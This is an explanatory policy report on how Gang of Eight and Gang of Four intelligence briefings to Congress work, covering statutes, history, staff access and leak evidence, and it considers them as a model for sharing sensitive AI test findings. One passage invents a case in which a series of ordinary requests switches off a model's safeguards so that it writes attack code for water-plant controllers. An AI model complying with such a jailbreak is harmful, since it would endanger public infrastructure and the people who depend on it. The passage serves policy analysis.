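# Gang of Eight briefings as a model for telling Congress about sensitive AI findings

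## What is the Gang of Eight, and why might AI findings be shared this way?

The Gang of Eight is the informal name for eight leaders of the United States Congress to whom the President can report especially sensitive covert actions. A covert action is a government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden, such as arming a rebel group through a third country. The President must ordinarily report covert actions to both intelligence committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which together have about forty members. If he judges an action too sensitive to share that widely, the law lets him report it to the Gang of Eight alone.

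Four of the eight members are party leaders: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The other four are the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee. They belong to the group because of the offices they hold, and nobody appoints them to it separately. Because each majority post is matched by a minority post, the group normally splits four to four between the parties, whoever won the last election.

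Journalists often use the name "Gang of Eight" more loosely. The Connecticut public radio station WSHU, in *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026), described a small group that hears about intelligence issues before the rest of Congress. That is a fair description of usual practice, but the statute covers only covert action. For other sensitive intelligence activities, administrations have by custom briefed only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, known as the "Gang of Four".

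The Gang of Eight's membership is about to change. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and Hakeem Jeffries will become Speaker if the House elects him when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era*. House Republicans chose Jim Jordan as minority leader over Steve Scalise, by 106 votes to 73, and Mike Johnson, the current Speaker, is leaving the leadership, as CBS News reported in *House GOP elects Jim Jordan as next leader in major shakeup*. In the Senate, the two party leaders will swap places. Republicans kept John Thune, as the Iowa radio station KSCJ reported in *Thune Reelected as Republican Party Leader in U.S. Senate* (2026), and Democrats chose Chuck Schumer on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge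 from Van Hollen* (2026).

| Seat | December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the House | Mike Johnson (R) | Hakeem Jeffries (D), if elected |
| House minority leader | Hakeem Jeffries (D) | Jim Jordan (R) |
| Senate majority leader | John Thune (R) | Chuck Schumer (D) |
| Senate minority leader | Chuck Schumer (D) | John Thune (R) |
| Chair, House intelligence committee | Rick Crawford (R) | Jim Himes (D) |
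| Senior minority member, House intelligence committee | Jim Himes (D) | A Republican |
| Chair, Senate intelligence committee | Tom Cotton (R) | Mark Warner (D), expected |
| Senior minority member, Senate intelligence committee | Mark Warner (D) | A Republican |

Himes told Reuters about his plans for the House committee in an interview that The Straits Times carried as *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies*. Warner's move is a little less certain. The Virginia radio station WVTF called him "in line" for the job in *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (2026). Jordan and Thune will choose who fills the two Republican seats. Despite the landslide, at least five of the eight members should stay on, each under a new title, and Jordan is the only certain newcomer.

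### The bargain

Underneath the arrangement is a trade. The executive tells Congress its secrets, and Congress limits who hears them.

Congress and the executive branch each have something the other needs. Congress controls the money and writes the law, but it has little chance of discovering a covert action by itself because covert actions are designed to be hidden. The executive has the information and wants the operation to stay secret while people's lives depend on it. It may also want congressional leaders to share responsibility, since a President who has consulted the opposition's leaders beforehand is in a better position if the operation goes wrong. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, quotes the report that accompanied the eight-member option when Congress wrote it in 1980, which spoke of leaders who would "share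 the President's burden on difficult decisions".

### How Congress arrived at eight

For the first 25 years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, the agency briefed Congress informally. Its directors occasionally talked to a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees, who asked few questions and kept few records. Some of these members preferred it that way. Senator Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts told the Senate in 1956 that it was the legislators who were reluctant, and that there were things he personally would rather not know.

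That ended in 1974, after press reports of CIA operations against the elected government of Chile. The Hughes-Ryan amendment, named for Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan, barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the President found the operation important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees. In practice, these were the six committees that handled armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs in the two chambers. Requiring the President to make a finding on every operation made it much harder for a White House to disown one later. The amendment also spread the reports to far more people than the chairmen who had been told before.

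The Senate then created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, both after long investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. The new committees were supposed to be the specialists, but Hughes-Ryan was still in force, so the number of committees receiving covert action reports rose to eight. For the executive branch, this was worse than either arrangement alone, because it had to report to both the specialists and the generalist committees.

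The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 changed the terms of the trade. The agencies accepted a duty to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities they had not yet begun. In exchange, they no longer had to report to the other committees. Senator Walter Huddleston of Kentucky had introduced the bill in February 1980, and it might have provided only for reports to the two committees if not for what happened in April.

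In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a military force to rescue American embassy staff held hostage in Iran. The mission failed. Carter had told neither congressional intelligence committee in advance, because he feared a leak, and his intelligence director, Stansfield Turner, briefed them only afterwards. Most members reportedly said they understood, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took the silence as a sign of distrust. He suggested that a future President with the same fear could tell a smaller number of members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Congressional Research Service cautiously suggests that such views contributed to the eight-member option. The Senate passed the bill containing that option by 89 votes to 1 on 3 June, less than six weeks after the rescue failed.

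Bayh was comparing eight informed members with none, and by that comparison the option is an obvious gain for Congress. But if the President would otherwise have told both full committees, the option excludes about thirty people who could have asked questions. Much of the later quarrel is about which of these situations applied to a given briefing, and outsiders usually cannot tell.

Congress tried to limit Gang of Eight briefings to exceptional cases. In 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair (in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels), the legislators who settled the final text of a new intelligence law wrote in an accompanying report that a President should use these briefings only for a covert action of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive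 branch to restrict knowledge of the action just as strictly among its own officials. The report explains what Congress meant but does not bind a President in the way the statute does.

In 2009 the House committee proposed letting the intelligence committees, instead of the President, decide when to limit a briefing. The White House threatened a veto and appealed to "a long tradition spanning decades of comity between the branches". Secrecy News (2009), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that the tradition went back only to 1980 and that Congress had already added to it once. The House accepted the Senate's milder changes, so the President kept the power to limit who was briefed.

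### Who may see a secret

The eight-member limit sits on top of a general system of secrecy, and it is easy to confuse the two.

The executive classifies information on national security grounds to restrict who may lawfully see it. It uses three levels. Information is Confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A clearance is the executive's judgement, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level. A cleared person must also need the information for their work. Officials place information about the most sensitive programmes in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers.

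Members of Congress do not hold security clearances; their office makes them eligible to see classified information. This is because the Constitution sets the qualifications for a seat and voters judge the candidates. If the executive branch could investigate legislators and deny some of them access, it would be choosing its own overseers. Congressional staff must go through the clearance process.

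Eligibility does not guarantee access. The agency that holds a document still decides, within what the law requires, whom to show it to, and the committees have their own rules. But the 527 voting members outside the Gang of Eight are as eligible as the eight inside it, so the group's size reflects what two branches of government settled on rather than a formal judgment of trustworthiness.

### Two kinds of finding

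The word "finding" can cause confusion because it has a special meaning in this field. A presidential finding is the President's written authorisation of a covert action. The term comes from Hughes-Ryan, which required the President to "find" that an operation was important. The President makes this decision before the operation, which is unlawful without it.

In this report, an AI finding is a result about a frontier developer or its models that comes from a test, an inspection or an incident report. Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI finding is a claim of fact, not something anyone authorises. It may be wrong, or out of date by the time anyone reads it, and a company may well have it before the government does.

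The difference matters legally because the eight-member option applies to covert actions, and even senior officials have disagreed about what counts as one. Before the Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair wrote that neither the Bush-era warrantless surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention and interrogation programme was a covert action, so the government should not have limited notice of either to the eight. He added that he had not yet seen the classified record. A few months later, Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action". Secrecy News noted the contradiction and found it unresolved. If officials like these can disagree about an interrogation programme, there is no serious case that a laboratory test of a chatbot is a covert action. Using the Gang of Eight for AI findings would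 mean copying the arrangement by new law or by custom, because the existing statute does not cover them.

### Why anyone would want to copy it

This model is attractive because some AI findings pose a similar dilemma. Their details are dangerous to publish, but legislators need to know at least some of them to do their job.

In an invented case, a federal testing centre finds that a series of ordinary-looking requests switches off an unreleased model's safeguards. The model then writes working attack code for a controller that many town water plants use, in 6 of 20 runs. The same requests work on an older model that millions of people already have, and the developer needs five weeks to repair it.

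For those five weeks, anyone who obtains the series of requests can use it. The testers' account of why the safeguards failed is sensitive for a different reason, because it describes the developer's engineering, which competitors would like to read about. This account may not be classified. Classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so what a company learns about its own product starts out as private property, and once officials have it, it is protected mostly by trade secret law.

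Legislators need to know that the failure happened and how bad it was, but they have little use for the recipe. They may have to decide whether any agency should be able to hold back a release, or who should have warned the water plants. They also need a way to check the executive, because an administration has a reason to play the result down if it wants the model on the market, or to play it up if it wants new powers over the industry.

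A one-page summary without the recipe would probably be enough for most members on most of this. But a member who suspects the summary is slanted needs the underlying runs, or an adviser who can read them. This makes a small closed briefing more attractive, because a few senior members could see everything and vouch for the summary to their colleagues.

These eight may not be the right few to tell. They hold their seats because of party rank or intelligence committee posts, and the committees that write law on and oversee subjects such as commercial technology have no seat of their own. Warner is a partial exception, since he told WVTF that one of his first goals as chairman would be a safety regime for AI, with rigorous testing before release that draws on experts from government, the developers and the companies that use their products. Testing on that scale would produce awkward results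 fairly often, and someone would have to decide which legislators could read them.

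## How does a restricted briefing work, and who may attend?

Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the title on war and national defence, sets out what the President must do before a covert action begins and whom he must tell. Most of this long section describes the ordinary procedure, and only one sentence provides for the eight-member option.

### The ordinary route

The President must first decide, in a written presidential finding, that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. In an emergency, he can decide before the finding is written, but someone must record the decision as he makes it and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

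The finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and disclose any plan to use outsiders such as a foreign company. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute.

The President must then ensure that both intelligence committees receive the finding in writing as soon as possible after he approves it and before the operation starts. From that point, the director of national intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. They must also give either committee the material it requests, including the legal basis for the action.

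Under section 3091 of the U.S. Code, the President does not need the committees' approval to go ahead. Senator Howard Baker pushed for that provision in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Telling only eight

The President may report to the Gang of Eight instead if he determines that limiting access is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute doesn't define these terms. Congress gave a narrower explanation in 1991, which referred to extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life, but a President who relied only on the statute's words would be within the law. No court or committee has to agree with his determination.

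He may also include other members of the congressional leadership, so eight is the minimum under this option.

Much of the ordinary procedure still applies. The finding must be in writing, and the eight must receive it before the operation starts. The chair of each intelligence committee must get a signed copy. The senior minority members are entitled to the report but have no statutory right to a copy. When one party controls both chambers, as Republicans do in December 2026 and Democrats will from January, both signed copies therefore go to that party. The President must also notify the eight in writing of any significant change to the operation.

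### Telling nobody beforehand

A President can also start an operation without first telling anyone in Congress. He must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service concluded that he then appears to lose the option of briefing only eight members, because he must now inform both full committees.

Congress and the White House never agreed on what "timely" means. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 law wrote that it meant "within a few days". President George H.W. Bush replied that he expected to give notice within a few days, but would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if the delay went beyond a few days. Congress had to settle for these assurances because it recognised that a statute could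 not rule out a constitutional claim.

The statute requires that the full committees be informed "in a timely fashion" only when neither they nor the Gang of Eight had advance notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) mistakenly describes this duty as following any briefing of the eight. That would delay the full committees' knowledge by only days or weeks, but under the statute the delay can last for years.

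### What Congress added in 2010

The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when their colleagues should hear of an operation. Senator Huddleston, who managed the bill on the floor, told the Senate that the full committees would learn of one "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate". The committees were supposed to write procedures for this. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in either committee's rules and could not establish whether the eight had ever made such a decision.

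Congress therefore put some limits into the statute through the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010, which President Obama signed on 7 October 2010.

The act requires the President to put his reasons for limiting access in writing. Previously, he had to give Congress a statement of reasons, but it did not have to be written.

It also created a review after 180 days. By then the President must either give all members of both committees access to the finding or submit a new statement of why the limit remains essential. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2013 that this second statement goes to all committee members, but under section 3093 it goes only to the Gang of Eight, who already know about the finding. They cannot overrule the President, and each new statement starts another 180 days, with no maximum number of renewals.

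The President must tell every member of the committees that he has given a restricted notice, and provide a general description of its subject "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" them. This may be the most useful of the changes. Excluded members could previously not know there was anything to ask about, and now they can at least press their chair for more. But the law sets no deadline for the description, and the President decides how general it is, so it could reveal very little.

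The act also listed six factors for the President to consider when deciding whether a new step under an existing finding is significant enough to report, including risk to life, cost and the diplomatic damage that exposure would cause.

A hypothetical operation shows how these rules work together. In February 2027, the President approves a CIA plan to secretly supply radios to a banned opposition movement abroad through a foreign trading company.

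| Date | What the President does | Who in Congress knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Signs the finding, which names the CIA and discloses the use of an outside company | Nobody |
| 3 February | Reports it to the eight with written reasons for the limit, and gives both committee chairs signed copies | The eight |
| 5 February | Tells all other committee members that a restricted notice exists, concerning "communications support abroad" | The eight know the plan; the others know that phrase |
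| 10 February | Lets the shipments begin | No change |
| 14 May | Notifies the eight that the CIA will also smuggle out the movement's leaders, at some risk to life, with written reasons for limiting this notice too | The eight know the new plan; the others get another general description |
| 2 August | Sends the eight a new statement, as the first 180 days on the finding end | No change |
| 10 November | Sends another, as the 180 days on the May notice end | No change |
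| 29 January 2028 | Opens the finding and the May notice to both committees, as the second 180 days on the finding end | All members of both committees |

The President has followed every rule, and most members of the committees have waited nearly a year to learn what the radios were for. He could have renewed the limit again in January.

If he had instead told nobody before the shipments began on 10 February, then under the interpretation Congress's negotiators gave in 1991, he would have had to inform both full committees within a few days, by about the middle of the month. A President who wants to keep the group that knows small for a long time therefore has good reason to brief the eight in advance.

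### The Gang of Four

All these safeguards apply only to covert action. Intelligence collection, such as tapping a foreign government's cables, follows different rules because section 3093's definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

Section 3092 of the U.S. Code requires the agencies to keep both intelligence committees fully and currently informed of collection and other intelligence activities, with no option to brief only eight or four members. Agencies have nonetheless long briefed only the Gang of Four, the leaders of the intelligence committees, on their most sensitive programmes. Rollins and Lange (2012), in *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, found no basis for this practice in statute or in either committee's rules. They described it as an informal procedure that predates the committees and that the committees'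 leaders have generally accepted.

The legal argument for briefing only a committee's leaders rests on the opening words of section 3092. Agencies must inform the intelligence committees "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". When James Clapper was seeking confirmation as director of national intelligence, he said this gave him some latitude over how, but not whether, to tell the committees about extremely sensitive matters. In rare cases, he said, he might at first brief only a committee's chair and vice chair. Leon Panetta, as nominee for CIA director, gave the example of information that would put lives at risk if disclosed. He promised to discuss with the committees' leaders when to inform the other members.

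This is a reasonable arrangement between people who trust each other, but it stretches the wording of the statute. The Senate report accompanying the original 1980 wording referred to withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of an operation in extremely rare circumstances. The agencies have turned that limit on what the committees hear into a limit on which members hear it. Section 3091 also bars reading the law as authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. Rollins and Lange noted that some critics consider Gang of Four briefings unlawful because no statute provides for them.

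The requirements for limiting notice depend on whether an activity is labelled covert action or collection. If the President limits notice of a covert action, he must make a formal determination, write down his reasons, revisit them after 180 days and tell the other committee members that something exists. If an agency takes a collection programme to the four, section 3092 requires none of this, and the programme can run for years without most of the committee learning that it exists. David Petraeus, seeking confirmation as CIA director in 2011, told senators that under current law "any limited notification" had to be reconsidered within 180 days. The statute requires that review only for covert action, so he was either describing the Gang of Eight alone or offering more than the law requires.

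The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2023 that a 2017 intelligence community directive requires agencies to follow oral notifications with written ones, generally within 14 days of deciding that an activity is reportable. But each agency decides for itself which of its activities are reportable, and the executive branch can rewrite its own directive.

The other rule, section 3091a of the U.S. Code, is firmer. Since 2022, it has barred an agency from creating a controlled access programme (a specially protected compartment for sensitive intelligence work) until the agency has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers and the four party leaders. In December 2024, Congress also banned spending on a new programme before the agency gives that notice. The director of national intelligence must brief the same people on every such programme at least twice a year.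 The section has no provision for confining these briefings to a few members. This makes it harder to hide a programme's existence from the committees, but it does not abolish the Gang of Four, since an agency might still give the committees a thin description and save the detail for their leaders.

The Congressional Research Service observed in the same 2023 report that administrations have also given Gang of Eight briefings on sensitive activities other than covert action, a practice the statute does not address. Whether a Gang of Eight briefing carries the safeguards of section 3093 therefore depends on its subject.

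### In the room

Section 3093 requires several documents, but a restricted briefing is mostly spoken. Rollins and Lange described Gang of Four notifications as generally oral, and observers called the early briefings held before the intelligence committees existed "often cursory".

Members usually cannot take material away to study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), senators may not store Top Secret material in their personal offices or discuss anything above Secret there. The House allows Top Secret storage only in a certified secure room. Representatives must also swear an oath, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information except as the House allows. The Senate does not require this oath, so only the four House members of the Gang of Eight have to take it.

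Whether members may take notes is a matter of practice. In a letter to President George W. Bush on 4 January 2006 about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained that members in these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Section 3093 contains none of these bans. The Congressional Research Service reported that any procedures that exist for the briefings seem to have come about at the executive branch's insistence.

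Members have sometimes decided for themselves whether to share what they were told. Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman under President Carter, recalled that Carter had told him some things that he would not tell the whole committee. Bayh and his vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept a couple of these to themselves and decided to share a couple of others with their colleagues. Rollins and Lange could find no statutory provision that clearly stops a committee's leaders from doing the same today. Members hold back mostly because they expect an administration whose confidence they break to tell them less next time.

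Section 3093 requires the President to keep a record of which members received a restricted notice and when, along with his written reasons for the restriction. It does not require anyone to record what the briefers said or what the members asked. If a member later insists that she objected, or that officials left out something important, the only evidence may be people's recollections, as in the dispute over what the CIA had told members about its interrogation programme.

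Congress could close some of these gaps by agreement, because section 3091 requires both the President and the committees to establish written procedures. As a precedent, the Senate committee signed an informal agreement in the 1980s with William Casey, the director of central intelligence, on how he would report covert actions. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described a 1986 addendum to these "Casey Accords", which provided for advance notice to the committee when an operation was first to supply significant military equipment. The two sides reportedly reached it several months after President Reagan had signed a secret finding authorising missile transfers to Iran. An agreement can set the form of a briefing, but the committee still depends on the executive to disclose that there is something to report.

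### Which staff may come

The statute lists the legislators who may hear a restricted notice but has no rule on their staff, whose attendance is in practice up to the executive branch. It sometimes lets the committees' staff directors, their most senior employees, attend Gang of Four briefings. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House intelligence committee from 2007, said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under the Bush administration. "We were at a huge disadvantage," he told *National Journal*.

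Excluding staff matters because few members of Congress are intelligence specialists, and even those who are have many other duties. A staff lawyer can spend a week checking a legal theory that a member hears only once, often from the officials who want her to accept it. Harman, by her own account, first learned of serious legal doubts about the surveillance programme when she telephoned a former CIA lawyer after the press had exposed the programme.

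Outside the restricted briefings, an aide's access depends on where he works. An aide needs further approval beyond an ordinary clearance to see Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers material about or derived from sensitive intelligence sources and methods. Covert actions and collection programmes very often involve such material.

A representative may have two cleared aides in a personal office, but neither may have compartmented access. The ban also covers staff whom a representative shares with a committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020), from the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that full-time committee staff and leadership staff can obtain compartmented access. Committee chairs decide which committee positions need a clearance, so a junior member of the House intelligence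 committee relies on experts whom someone else chose.

Senators may have two cleared personal aides, or three if they serve on certain committees, such as Armed Services and Foreign Relations. A senator can ask the majority or minority leader to waive the limit.

It is less clear whether these aides can get compartmented access. POGO wrote in 2020 that senators' personal staff could not get it through their personal-office jobs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) traced the restriction to an old agreement between the executive branch and Senate leaders, and reported that a bipartisan majority of senators had asked for full access for one aide per office. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 account lists the ban for the House but no equivalent for the Senate, which is consistent with the Senate having relaxed its rule but does not prove it.

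Each member of the Senate intelligence committee picks one aide, who is formally a committee employee and holds a Top Secret clearance with compartmented access. The House committee had no equivalent in 2020. In March 2016 eight of its members asked for money to clear one aide from each of their personal offices to help with intelligence oversight, according to the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank that wanted the House to copy the Senate's arrangement. In *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers*, POGO more modestly proposed letting representatives on key committees get compartmented access for one of their two cleared aides.

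These reforms would help members of the full committees understand what the agencies tell them, but they would not get any aides into restricted briefings. The staff directors and many of the committees' lawyers already hold the highest clearances, but the executive branch has often kept them out.

### Who decides who needs to know

In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*, law professor Kathleen Clark argued that congressional leaders had for decades accepted the executive's demand that they keep certain information from their staff, whatever their clearance, and that this had severely limited Congress's ability to understand important programmes. She offered several constitutional arguments that Congress has a right to share such information with its lawyers and other experts. She also reviewed past disclosures by Congress and concluded that members were a greater danger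 to secrecy than staff.

Clark used "counsel" to mean expert advice in general, as the legal blog Point of Order explained in *Kathleen Clark on the "Right to Counsel" in Intelligence Oversight* (2011). The term would cover an engineer who can explain what a surveillance system collects as well as a lawyer who can explain whether the system is legal.

Her modest remedy was for the intelligence committees to adopt rules making clear that their leaders may share what they hear, including about covert actions, with cleared staff when oversight requires it. The blog's author basically agreed. The proposal's practical advantage is that Congress could carry it out without passing a law that the President could veto, because no statute clearly forbids such sharing.

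The executive branch holds that even an aide with a security clearance may see a particular secret only if his work requires it. It also maintains that the agency where the information originated decides whether he needs it, while congressional rules give that decision to the relevant congressional office, as POGO explained.

The executive's position makes some sense. The agency knows better than anyone in Congress how much harm a leak would do, because it knows whose life would be at risk. If the President has lawfully decided that most members of the intelligence committees should not see a finding, it would be odd for an aide to have a stronger claim to see it than they do. The Justice Department made a broader argument for executive control in 1996, when it said that Congress could not constitutionally give lower-ranking officials a right to pass national security information to a member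 without permission.

But the agency is also the body under scrutiny. It has an interest in facing a member who has no lawyer beside her, so it would be strange to let it decide how much help she needs to question it. If she has a duty to judge whether a programme is lawful, and cannot do that without legal advice, then her lawyer also needs to know what the programme does. Executive officials follow the same reasoning when they consult their own lawyers and technicians before approving complicated operations. In October 2017 about 1.2 million federal employees and contractors with access to classified information held Top Secret clearances, by POGO's count. In April 2019 the whole Senate had 284 staff with compartmented access. Most of the 1.2 million would never hear of a given covert action, but the figures make it hard to believe that one cleared lawyer for each of the eight members would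 be the main security risk.

So far Congress has mostly deferred. The House intelligence committee's rules allow the executive branch to request limits on who outside the committee sees its material. A Senate text on compartmented access for personal aides, which POGO (2020) reprinted, expressly left the executive's "need-to-know" determinations in place. The committees could adopt Clark's rule at their next organising meeting in January 2027. An administration that disliked the rule could then tell the eight less, and they would have trouble noticing because they would have only the briefers' account.

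## Does briefing fewer legislators prevent leaks?

Briefing fewer legislators probably prevents some leaks. But the effect is likely small when hundreds of officials already know the secret, and nobody has good enough data to measure it.

The basic argument, that briefing fewer legislators lowers the risk of a leak, is sound. After President Carter kept the 1980 Iran rescue mission from the Senate intelligence committee, a senior Republican on the committee defended the decision. "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life," he said, in an account that Rollins and Lange quoted. Birch Bayh, the committee's chairman, thought his members would have kept quiet, because "any leaker of that information would be hung up by his thumbs".

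Both men could be right. Every extra listener adds some risk, but a few dozen frightened legislators may add very little to the risk from the officials who planned the mission. Anyone choosing between briefing eight members and briefing forty would want to know how often legislators and officials each leak.

### Counting leaks

Leakers try to stay anonymous, so the available counts of leaks mostly don't identify the source. This makes the counts hard to use for judging whether briefing fewer legislators prevents leaks.

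Agencies reported 37 leak cases to the Justice Department in 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016*). Agencies file these reports when they see their own classified information in the press, usually before anyone knows who leaked it. The Intercept (2021) wrote that only some reports lead to investigations and that a small fraction are likely to end in criminal charges. *The Leaky Leviathan*, by the law professor David Pozen, observes that the government "leaks like a sieve" but almost never enforces the laws against leaking.

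Some apparent leaks are authorised disclosures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the National Security Agency told the House intelligence committee in a memorandum that intelligence officials had given classified information to reporters with permission at least three times in 2013. The information stayed classified, so an outsider counting secrets in newspapers could not tell these disclosures from unauthorised ones.

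Nearly all of the many claims made in the 1980s about which branch leaked more came from people with a stake in the answer. In 1985 William Casey, the CIA director, accused the Senate committee of compromising secrets. Patrick Leahy, its senior Democrat, replied that the administration was the source and that Casey wanted to be rid of congressional oversight (*Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*, Los Angeles Times). In April 1986 the committee's Republican chairman, Dave Durenberger, also said that executive officials were largely to blame (Engelberg, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*, 1986). He repeated the charge that September on a panel with Casey (Connell, *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks*, 1986).

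Durenberger is a little more credible than Leahy because he was accusing a President of his own party. But he was also defending the committee he chaired. The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized* noted that he often criticised Reagan and appeared to be answering suggestions that personal turmoil had compromised his oversight role.

*Plugging the Torrent of Secrets*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from the same period, reported that the administration had identified two of its own appointees, one at the State Department and one at the Pentagon, as sources of leaks and had dismissed them. The article argued that officials leak selectively to win policy disputes inside the government. That is plausible, since officials hear about policies early and often lose arguments over them. But we can't tell from two dismissals what proportion of leaks came from the executive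 branch.

In the CIA's *DCI Presentation on Leaks for Intelligence Oversight Committees*, a director asking Congress for help with leaks pointed to the number of people across the government who read sensitive intelligence. He said that relatively few people received highly sensitive intelligence in 1947, but that more people than ever had since come to rely on it.

The best evidence in Congress's favour comes from L. Britt Snider's histories of its dealings with the CIA. In *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, Snider wrote that Congress "has generally demonstrated a willingness to protect the intelligence it has been given". He based much of that study on off-the-record interviews with more than 50 legislators, staff and officials. Outsiders can't check his judgement against a list of leaks, but his interviewees included intelligence officials, who had good reason to complain if Congress was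 careless.

The creation of the intelligence committees was also a rough natural experiment. Before then, only 10 or 12 legislators had access to CIA information at any one time, according to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*. The two committees alone had 28 members and started with about 70 staff between them, which made senior CIA officers uneasy. But the executive branch grew more confident in the committees over the next few years, and in 1978 President Carter ordered the agencies to keep them fully and currently informed. He probably would not have done that if the larger group had been leaking heavily.

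But the committees had changed more than the number of readers. Party leaders took care to appoint responsible members. The committees built secure offices, adopted rules at least comparable to the executive branch's, and were usually willing to limit who saw the most sensitive material. So the experiment better supports the idea that careful handling can make up for a larger audience than the idea that audience size doesn't matter.

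### Leaks from Congress

Secrets have reached the press soon after Congress heard them, but the individual cases don't clearly support either side of the argument.

Limiting secrets to a few legislators did not guarantee secrecy. In April 1974, under the old system in which very few legislators heard the CIA's secrets, CIA director William Colby testified to a House subcommittee about the agency's efforts to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Much of his testimony reached the *New York Times*. Two years later someone leaked the draft report of the House's Pike committee, which had investigated the intelligence agencies, and the *Village Voice* printed it before the security review was complete. The House responded by blocking official publication of the report and disbanding the committee.

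The Toshiba affair of 1987 suggests that briefing fewer legislators does not always prevent leaks. CIA analysts briefed several committees on the Japanese company's alleged sale of submarine-quieting technology to the Soviet Union, then repeatedly briefed a small group of representatives who wanted to keep sanctions on the company. Snider wrote that the most damaging information soon appeared in the press and that several newspapers profiled the CIA's main briefer. The representatives in the small group all wanted the same policy, and the briefings helped their case, so the choice of legislators may matter more than their number.

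The leak about Manuel Noriega shows how hard it is to assign blame. The *Washington Post* reported that President Reagan had authorised covert action to help oust Noriega, Panama's leader, and a White House aide said this proved that "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". The chairman and the senior Republican of the Senate intelligence committee replied that reporters had questioned them before the committee was briefed, and accused the administration of setting them up. *Time* reported that the *Post*'s editors said they had used sources in both branches. If so, restricting the briefing might have slowed the story, but the *Post* would still have had its executive-branch sources.

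In other cases the executive branch seems to have leaked first. In 1970 the press reported leaks, attributed to administration officials, about a possible expansion of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. When the House Armed Services Committee asked to see photographs, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, objected to sharing anything on the subject with Congress.

None of these disclosures is known to have come from a notice limited to the Gang of Eight. The Colby and Pike leaks happened before the eight-member option existed, and the Toshiba briefings concerned a trade violation. The Noriega operation was a covert action, but the administration briefed the Senate committee on it.

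### What investigators could prove

The Justice Department has powers that historians lack, such as obtaining phone and email records, but it has had little success tracing leaks back to Congress.

In 2017 the Justice Department opened four investigations after CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published classified information. Prosecutors obtained records of 2 members of Congress and 43 people who were congressional staff when the articles appeared, according to *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), by the department's Office of the Inspector General. Most of the records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not the content of the messages. Both members were Democrats. Of the staff, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and 2 held nonpartisan jobs.

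The department charged nobody with leaking in any of the four investigations, and all of them are closed.

Most of the staff came under suspicion only because they had received the information, or might have seen it, as part of their work shortly before the press published it. The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had political or retaliatory motives. But he warned that seeking records based on timing alone could discourage Congress from overseeing the executive branch. Dozens of staff had become part of a criminal investigation "for nothing more than performing constitutionally authorized oversight", according to a passage quoted in MPR News' *Trump-era Justice Department subpoenaed congressional staffers, watchdog finds* (2024).

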